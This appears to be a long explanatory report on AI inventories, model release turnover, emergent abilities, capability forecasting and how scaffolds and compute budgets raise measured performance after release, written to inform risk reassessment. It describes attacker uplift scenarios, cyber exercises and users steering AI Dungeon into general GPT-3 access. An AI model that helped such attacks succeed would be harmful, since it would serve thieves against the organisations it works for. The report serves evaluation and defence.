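A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used code library, a company with an SBOM for each product can search for the library and find the affected products in minutes. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets.

The two dominant inventory formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security group OWASP. SPDX added profiles for AI and for datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX version 1.7, which covers machine learning models along with software, hardware and services. Organisations tend to choose SPDX for licensing and provenance and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in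 the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), an account of how the SPDX profiles were developed.

For the payroll agent, the vendor would run a tool that lists each component: the agent's own code, the libraries it uses, Model M and the search index for the staff handbook. The list gives each component's identifier, version and producer, and the vendor adds a fingerprint where it has the file. The tool then records relationships, for instance that the product includes Model M or that one model derives from another. Records of derivation help in tracing modified copies. In CycloneDX the vendor can also attach a model card. erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, the documentation of a code library for the format, describes the card as covering intended uses and limitations, and typically training parameters, datasets and performance metrics. The vendor signs the finished list and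 should raise the list's version number whenever it changes the contents.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) and the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries jointly published minimum elements for such lists. The guidance sorts the elements into seven clusters: the list itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance indicators. The guidance is voluntary, and *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act that will bind companies once they take effect.

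The system timestamp is one of the most useful G7 elements for reassessment. It gives the date of the latest update to any part of the system, including its models. If the payroll agent's vendor reissued its list after every update, the company could compare timestamps each night and learn that something had changed, though it might have to ask what. But the G7 group's timestamp element doesn't set how often the list must be reissued, and if a producer gives no version number, the version should be listed as unknown. The payroll company could therefore receive a correct list and still be unable to tell from it which version it is running.

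Hosted AI does not fit this approach easily. In an update of the minimum elements for all software, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) names AI systems and cloud services as types that may need additional elements, and the payroll agent belongs to both types.

#### The parts that are hard to write down

The SPDX working group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. The AI profile has 20 fields, of which only five are compulsory, because the group preferred a short list that people would fill in to a complete one. It left configuration and deployment for version 3.1 because they were difficult to capture. That was reasonable for a first version, but without those fields an inventory would not show the payroll agent's new permission.

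CycloneDX goes further, since its components can represent configurations as well as models. However, according to the project's notes, settings vary too much between models for CycloneDX to list them all, so users may define their own. A vendor can therefore record almost anything, but a customer's software may not recognise it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a broader move in both formats towards treating AI systems as dynamic, with behaviour that depends on their data, settings, running environment and the passage of time.

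Filling in the fields also takes a lot of work. Rajbahadur and colleagues report a trial at a large multinational software company, where web scraping and suppliers' interfaces could fill in 40% of the fields for third-party models. Staff would have to find the rest by hand or leave it out. The paper also quotes a machine learning engineer at a startup who said that companies like his usually give documentation a low priority. The evidence comes from only one company and ten interviews, but it is plausible given how hard it is to document somebody else's software.

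Automation can help a company that builds its own models. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that extracts records from the software developers use to manage training, then uses a language model to turn them into an SPDX list. The buyer of a hosted model doesn't have access to those records. The finished list also needs checking, because language models sometimes invent plausible details.

Capability is the largest gap in an AI inventory. The G7 elements place it in the model description, alongside known limitations and the model's ancestry. A supplier could write "answers payroll questions and drafts corrections" there, and the description could remain true through several new models, even if they could also do other things. Performance figures are more informative, but they cover only the tasks somebody chose to test. Unlike the presence of a software library in a product, what a model can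 do depends on the tools, prompts and effort that testers give it. An inventory can record a dated result, such as "solved 12 of 40 security exercises in March, with a command line and one hour for each", but that doesn't establish what the model would do with a better scaffold in June.

Bills of materials exist to trace components and their weaknesses. If researchers discover that someone has poisoned a public dataset, a company with good lists can find every model it uses that was trained on that dataset. But even a complete list of components is not an assessment of what the system can do.

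### Inventories in the draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST has begun to apply its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds considerations for each outcome in the framework, arranged in three columns. "Secure" is about protecting an organisation's AI systems, "Defend" is about using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" is about attackers who use AI.

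For software inventories, the draft warns that companies may struggle to keep a current list because suppliers increasingly embed AI in existing products. It then asks for much of what a full entry needs: models, APIs (the interfaces through which programs use a service), keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. But it asks for these only under Defend. A reader would look for advice on the payroll agent under Secure, where the draft mostly says that standard practices apply and adds that AI inside purchased systems may be hard to identify. For services from suppliers, it says inventory methods "do not change in an AI-context".

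This placement is odd, because a company needs to know an agent's permissions whether the agent looks for intruders or corrects payslips. The need is arguably greater for the payslip agent, since the security team already monitors its own tools. Moving one sentence in the final version could fix the problem.

In the Secure column, Megas and colleagues give data inventories a proposed priority of 1, against 2 for software inventories, and ask organisations to track where training data came from and how they transformed it. They also call for new classifications for AI systems when ranking assets, but do not propose any. In the part on threats, they warn that systems based on language models can operate autonomously, sometimes with the ability to run arbitrary code, and may respond unexpectedly to unfamiliar input. However, they do not add inventory fields for a system's capabilities or the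 date of its last test.

NIST dates this early draft to 16 December 2025 and accepted comments on it until 30 January 2026. It planned to publish the next stage, an initial public draft, during 2026.

### What real inventories leave out

The US government has kept AI inventories for several years. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires most federal agencies to inventory their uses of AI at least once a year. Each entry is a use case, such as sorting benefit claims. Listing use cases makes it easier to ask who could be harmed but harder to notice change, because the use case stays the same when an agency replaces the model.

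Inventories have also been incomplete. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only five of 20 agencies' inventories gave comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. These problems arose even though the agencies had a legal duty to keep an inventory and a central office was asking for it. The audit predates the current memorandum, and agencies may well have improved since.

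In private companies, staff also use AI tools that nobody approved. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells AI assistants to employers, and some employers may allow staff to bring their own tools. But even if the true figure were half that, an inventory built from purchase records would miss a lot of use.

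Network monitoring can find some AI use. Megas and colleagues suggest distinguishing the internal traffic that AI tools generate from the traffic that people or ordinary automated programs generate. This method resembles CISA's automated asset discovery and could reveal a payroll clerk who pastes salary tables into a chatbot on an office computer. It wouldn't reveal the same clerk using a phone on a mobile network, or an AI feature that a vendor has switched on inside software the company already runs.

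### How fast the models change

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model leads. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 leaders through June 2026. The median lead among those 17 lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. At that pace, the leader would change about seven times between yearly reviews and nearly twice between quarterly ones.

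In the first six months of 2026, new leaders appeared in February, March and April. Some margins were tiny. In February GPT-5.3 Codex overtook GPT-5.2 Pro by 155.9 to 154.7, although the uncertainty on each score was several points. Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day, scored 155.6. In June Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 below the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, so a slight recalculation would have added a fourth month. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new leader and acknowledges that several leads would have lasted longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

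A new market leader does not change what an organisation runs. If the payroll agent uses Model M, it still uses Model M on the day a competitor releases something better. The release matters indirectly, because thieves may be able to rent the better model. That is a reason to review the payroll system's defences, but it doesn't make the existing assessment of the agent wrong.

For that assessment, the better measure is how often a company's own supplier releases a replacement. Epoch AI's release dates give a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and five more Opus models by 28 May 2026, one every 74 days on average. Four of the five gaps were shorter than a quarter. OpenAI released four successors to GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026, about one every 65 days. If a vendor always moved its product to the newest Opus, a customer that assessed the product on 2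 January 2026 would have tested version 4.5. By the end of May, the product would have been running on 4.8, the third replacement since the test.

Many customers can keep the model they use from changing by choosing a dated snapshot, which stays available until the supplier retires it. How long that takes varies widely. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 Preview from its API in July 2025, less than five months after release, although the "preview" label suggested it might be temporary. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus available for about 22 months, until January 2026. A yearly review would have covered Claude 3 Opus at least once but could have missed GPT-4.5 Preview.

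Suppliers announce model retirements in advance. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models. That is shorter than the gap between two quarterly reviews, so a customer that reads such notices only at its reviews could find that the model it assessed last time has already been retired. An easy remedy is to record the retirement date in the inventory entry when the supplier announces it, and to schedule tests of the replacement before that date.

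## Capabilities that appear as models are scaled up

A company that knows its supplier will retire Model M in September can schedule tests of the replacement for August, but it also has to decide what to test. January's results plus a margin would probably be enough if each new model were slightly better than the last at everything, but many researchers think progress is less orderly. Some say that abilities jump, meaning that one model almost always fails at a task and the next usually succeeds. Others say only that nobody can reliably predict an ability before the model exists. A third concern is that models have abilities nobody has tested for. People often use "emergence" for all three claims, but each is a reason for a different change to a reassessment schedule.

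### Scaling laws

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how far off these predictions are. For one token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 1 gives 0.

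Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that this loss falls as a power law when developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data or the computation they spend on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C can stand for size, data or computation. L∞ is the floor below which scaling cannot reduce the loss, and researchers fit A and α to their measurements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Kaplan's estimates of α, which are small: about 0.076 for the number of parameters (the model's weights) and 0.095 for the amount of data. If we ignore this floor, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a loss about 16% lower, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

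The returns are poor but dependable, so developers can plan a very expensive training run with some confidence about its final loss. The formula summarizes measurements over a large range and could fail outside it. A more immediate problem for an assessor is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a payroll office that learns a new model's loss is 5% lower still doesn't know whether the model can add up a payslip.

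### The claim that abilities emerge

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, collected cases in which loss fell smoothly while a specific skill appeared abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

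Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's loss and its individual skills to predicting the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Similarly, a model's loss is easier to predict than its performance on one skill, because that skill is a tiny part of everything the loss averages over.

A few months later Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their examples included arithmetic, answering questions in Persian, and gains from asking a model to write out its reasoning, which helped only once models had around 100 billion parameters.

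The best example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" may be Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example first. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance. The developers knew GPT-3 better than anyone and their explanation was reasonable, but more scale turned out to be enough.

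However, a model's size is only a rough guide to what it can do. Wei and colleagues also found 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest that better training data and some design changes may explain the difference. A rule that starts an assessment at a fixed amount of training computation could therefore miss models that gain an ability below that amount.

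### How the choice of score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a token right then rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens, and the scorer gives a point only when all of them are right, the chance of a point is roughly p^L. For a 20-token answer:

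| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected in 20 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

When researchers mark whole answers, models appear to go from failing a task to sometimes succeeding, then usually succeeding. Counting the wrong tokens in the same answers shows steady improvement, because the expected number of errors is L × (1 − p). The formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. A model that misreads a question will tend to get many tokens wrong together. But the formula matched the shape of the published curves fairly well.

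Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in scores even when the answer is a single token. Suppose a question has two options, and a smaller model gives the right one a probability of 0.45 while a larger model gives it 0.55. Accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Small tests can miss an ability that a model has only weakly. On a 50-question test, a model with 1% accuracy would get every question wrong more often than not, and the tester would probably report that the ability was absent. On a 1,000-question test, the same model would get about 10 right.

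Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. The jump disappeared when they counted token errors. It also disappeared under the original all-or-nothing score when they used enough questions to measure low accuracies, since even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, switching from multiple-choice grade to the Brier score removed the jumps. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in small image models by choosing a strict enough score.

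This is strong evidence about a large share of the published cases, but as Schaeffer and colleagues say, it doesn't show that jumps never happen. They couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they didn't test some of the best-known examples.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved with scale even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But this didn't let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise, which testers need to know if they want warning of an ability.

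### When only the finished task counts

An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one. Suppose a thief needs a model to complete 20 steps to break into a payroll system and redirect the salaries, and one mistake locks him out. He gains nothing from a model that gets 16 steps right. As the chance of success on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, his chance of stealing the money rises from 1% to 36%. The smooth measure is better for predicting this increase, but the all-or-nothing score tracks the harm.

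How sharply an attacker's chance of success rises as a model becomes more reliable depends on his circumstances. If he can retry without being noticed, a success rate of 1% is already dangerous, because 100 attempts would give him about a 63% chance of at least one success. If he is skilled enough to repair one wrong step, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time lets him complete a 20-step task 39% of the time instead of 12%. A test that gives the model one attempt and no human help could therefore miss the point at which the model becomes useful to a competent criminal.

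Testers should record both the number of attacks completed and the step at which each attempt fails. A tester who writes down only "0 of 50 attacks completed" can't distinguish a model that fails at step 2 from one that fails at step 19. An organisation should want to retest the second model much sooner.

### Jumps under smooth measures

Later work suggests that some jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared the loss and task performance of models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a specific threshold, even when performance was measured with continuous metrics. On those tasks, results from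 models with a loss above the threshold gave no useful trend to extrapolate.

A developer could use this by testing more often as its training loss approaches a level at which earlier models gained abilities, but it would have to keep the training data the same. Du and colleagues kept the data, architecture and tokenization fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later research which found that the relationship between loss and ability held when the architecture and tokenization changed, as long as the data did not. Developers change their data often, and customers usually can't see the loss.

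Luck in training explains some of the other jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of their training examples. The models learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers than they had practised on. At many model sizes, most runs did either well or badly, with few in between. Choosing different seeds could therefore produce either a smooth scaling curve or a sudden breakthrough.

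Suppose 3 in 10 training runs produce a model with the skill at one size, and 8 in 10 do at the next. The average improves steadily, but any single model either has the skill or lacks it. Because of the cost, a developer will usually train its largest model only once, so it sees only one random outcome.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar behaviour within a single training run. The researchers used Pythia, a public family of models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. Skills appeared suddenly and at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task. GPT-3 is about 400 times larger than the largest of these models, so how much of this randomness remains in commercial systems is unclear. There may be less of it, since larger models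 are more likely to learn a given skill in any one run.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in capability but not all, because others also appear in continuous measures and inside the network.

If abilities can increase suddenly from one model to the next, an organisation should test each new model rather than test once a year, which is too rare if three models arrive in that time and unnecessary if none does. It shouldn't treat an old model's low score as evidence about the new one, or assume that a retrained model has the same skills because its size and training method are the same. Developers can also test saved copies during training. GPT-3's addition score rose from 8% to 80% between two models that differed 13-fold in size, and more closely spaced tests might have shown more of the increase.

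### Predicting the next model

Even an ability that grows smoothly can surprise people who don't know how fast it is growing. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers could use models that do no better than chance on a task to predict whether the next model would improve. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear in less capable models. They then fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and fitted a curve to predict when the ability would emerge without fine-tuning. They tested the method on four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems. In some cases, it accurately predicted emergence in models trained with up to four times as much computation as the small ones.

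That would give a useful but short early warning. The step from GPT-3 to PaLM on Word in Context was about an eightfold increase in training compute. A developer also needs examples of the task to fine-tune on, which it may be reluctant to assemble if the task is designing a weapon.

Another method uses existing models, which avoids the cost of training new ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analysed about 100 public models. The models' benchmark scores reflected a small number of underlying abilities, and model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into those abilities. When plotted against these underlying abilities, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models. Results on simpler tests also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform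 as an agent. This is encouraging for customers, who can see public scores but not training data.

However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on predicting task performance from loss and found a close fit to a linear law only 39% of the time. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the experimental setting could change the trend completely.

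Performance may still be predictable when one family of curves fits it poorly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for S-shaped curves. Both figures look small next to the failures that Lourie and colleagues describe, but averages can hide large errors on individual tasks. If those errors are in percentage points, the network could miss two of the 66 tasks by 30 points each and still have an average error of 1.99. An assessor concerned about one dangerous ability would also want to know the worst errors.

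Another reason for caution about all these methods is that they mostly relate abilities to pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Developers now also improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and by letting them compute for longer before they answer.

### How expert forecasts have fared

People can also forecast by judgement, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of such forecasts, has collected several years of results on AI. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

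Superforecasters and experts both did worse on AI. Models scored higher than participants expected on MMLU, on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and on QuALITY, a reading test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress most. Experts gave the results that models reached a probability of 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). None of these is a terrible forecast by itself, since things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. It is more worrying that all three underestimated progress.

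The institute's later surveys showed the same pattern. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A note under the post says that the hard set had 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so GPT-5.2's five added two to the total. The miss is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, but an organisation that had planned to reassess when experts expected a score of 33% would still have been more than four years late.

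In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that before the survey closed, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

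In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a member of the institute's panel, scores his own forecasts. He expected more progress than most of the panel did on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and forecast that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026. He reports that they reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes his error partly to assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its earlier rate. He also finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

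These are a handful of benchmarks from a period when progress sped up, and forecasters who have corrected for the speedup could overshoot if progress slows. But for safety, testing too late is the worse error, because it leaves an unexamined model in use, while testing too early only wastes some staff time. It therefore makes sense to use forecasts to bring assessments forward but never to postpone them. If Snell's method suggests that the next model will be able to write working attack code, the developer should prepare tests and safeguards before training ends. The developer should test the finished model even if the method suggests that it won't have this ability.

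### Abilities that nobody tested for

Everything above assumes that someone has chosen a task and is measuring it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model accepts almost any input, so a whole area of skill can stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. An inventory would have listed it as a game, but players worked out how to make it discuss any subject, which gave them something close to general access to GPT-3.

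Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, based on their records. They don't think anyone should use a language model for this. They chose the task because nobody had designed the models for it and because the potential for harm was obvious. A company that gives staff a general-purpose assistant could find a manager using it to make similar predictions about job applicants.

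This problem would remain even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every jump and forecasters had perfect methods. An ability that grows smoothly over five generations of models can still come as a surprise in the sixth if nobody measured it earlier. Wei and colleagues similarly write that developers did not explicitly train models for the tasks they can do after seeing a few examples, and probably don't know the full range of those tasks.

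More frequent testing does little to reveal new capabilities. If a payroll company asked its chatbot the same payslip questions every week, it would only detect a decline in accuracy sooner. The company would do better to keep the routine test infrequent and spend the time saved on open-ended exploration of each new model by people who know the payroll system and try to misuse it.

One company's staff will find only a small part of what a widely used model can do, and will have to learn the rest from others. A credible report that someone has got a model to do something new and dangerous should start a review at every company that uses that model, much as a new entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws does at federal agencies.

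## Capability gains after release without new training

Suppose testers record in the inventory that Model M solved 12 of 40 security exercises in March. In June another team gives it a better scaffold and more time, and it solves 20. The model's weights have not changed, so it could presumably have solved the extra eight in March with the same help.

The March result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a failure could come from a poor prompt, a missing tool or a time limit. A success shows that the model can do the exercise, unless it was lucky or had seen the answer in training. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing time and sometimes further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't report the elicitation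 is a claim about only one test configuration.

### Ways to get more from the same weights

A better prompt is usually the easiest way to improve a model's performance after release without new training. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so it can do little calculation if it has to answer at once. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model can write down intermediate results and build on them. Tools help with work that a model does badly or can't do alone, such as long multiplication or running a program to see whether it crashes. A scaffold runs the model in a loop where it takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action.

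Other methods mostly use more computation. A user can let the model reason for longer, or have it try a task 100 times and keep the best attempt, which works well when there is a way to check the attempts. Several instances of a model can also share a task. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a scaffold called Triframe, in which one instance suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others compare the proposals to choose the best one to carry out. None of these methods is certain to help, and *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the gains from extra computing time depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

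In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made this argument early and proposed a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with computation C, and a better prompt or tool then raises its score. If a model without the improvement would need training computation C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

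The estimate for step-by-step reasoning compares two sizes of Google's PaLM. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the 540-billion-parameter version took about nine times as much computation to train as the 62-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one when its prompt included a few worked examples of reasoning. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 9. The prompt required no training, but each answer took up to ten times as much computation.

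The figure of nine is probably too high. Google had trained the larger PaLM on too little text for its size, which made it easier to beat, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with later models. The unit also can't be applied when no model can do the task unaided, as with operating laboratory equipment. But most of the improvements they surveyed, some of which involved fine-tuning, had gains above 5 on at least some tests.

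### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

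| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
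| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning and, when the conversation gets long, replaces the earlier part with a compressed version.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem in July. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the September comparison itself and also found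 a large difference.

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model on the same date, so the difference between them does not show progress over time. The harness explains only part of it, because these two best scores also used different effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the difference is 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a large increase.

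ARC Prize will publish both scores in future. The Standard harness is better for ranking models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, but the higher score matters more for risk assessment. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so customers had a more capable system than the official score suggested. The better runs were also cheaper, so cost would not have deterred anyone. The effect may be unusually large here because a model that loses what it has learned will do badly at games with hidden rules.

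### The same models with larger budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, kept the scaffold fixed and varied the computing budget. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on most of five benchmarks and let them submit repeated answers. In half the runs, the model received automated feedback on whether each answer was right.

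| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

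The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to token budgets that were already large. That explanation doesn't apply to HealthBench, where the usual budget is tiny and extra tokens still barely helped.

Gains in hacking ability are more worrying. AISI tested ten models on 71 exercises that involved attacking a system to find hidden text, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI also measures a model's time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

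Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the hardest ones first. A fixed budget also distorts trends, because newer models make better use of large budgets. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An organisation that used the 2.5-million-token trend to schedule its next assessment would probably schedule it too late.

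Telling models whether their answers were right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A thief gets this kind of feedback, unlike a student in an exam, because he can see whether a break-in worked. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same budget, counting a success if any of the ten was right. Splitting the budget this way raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average barely changed, and three of the newest models did worse, apparently because they make better use of one long attempt.

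Scaffolds can matter as much as budgets. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop, one wrote a plan first, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's gap was about 6 points. The simple loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the test can't show how much of the gap came from planning or dividing the work. That distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker, who could change the tool and the scaffold together.

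### Are the gains modest or foreseeable?

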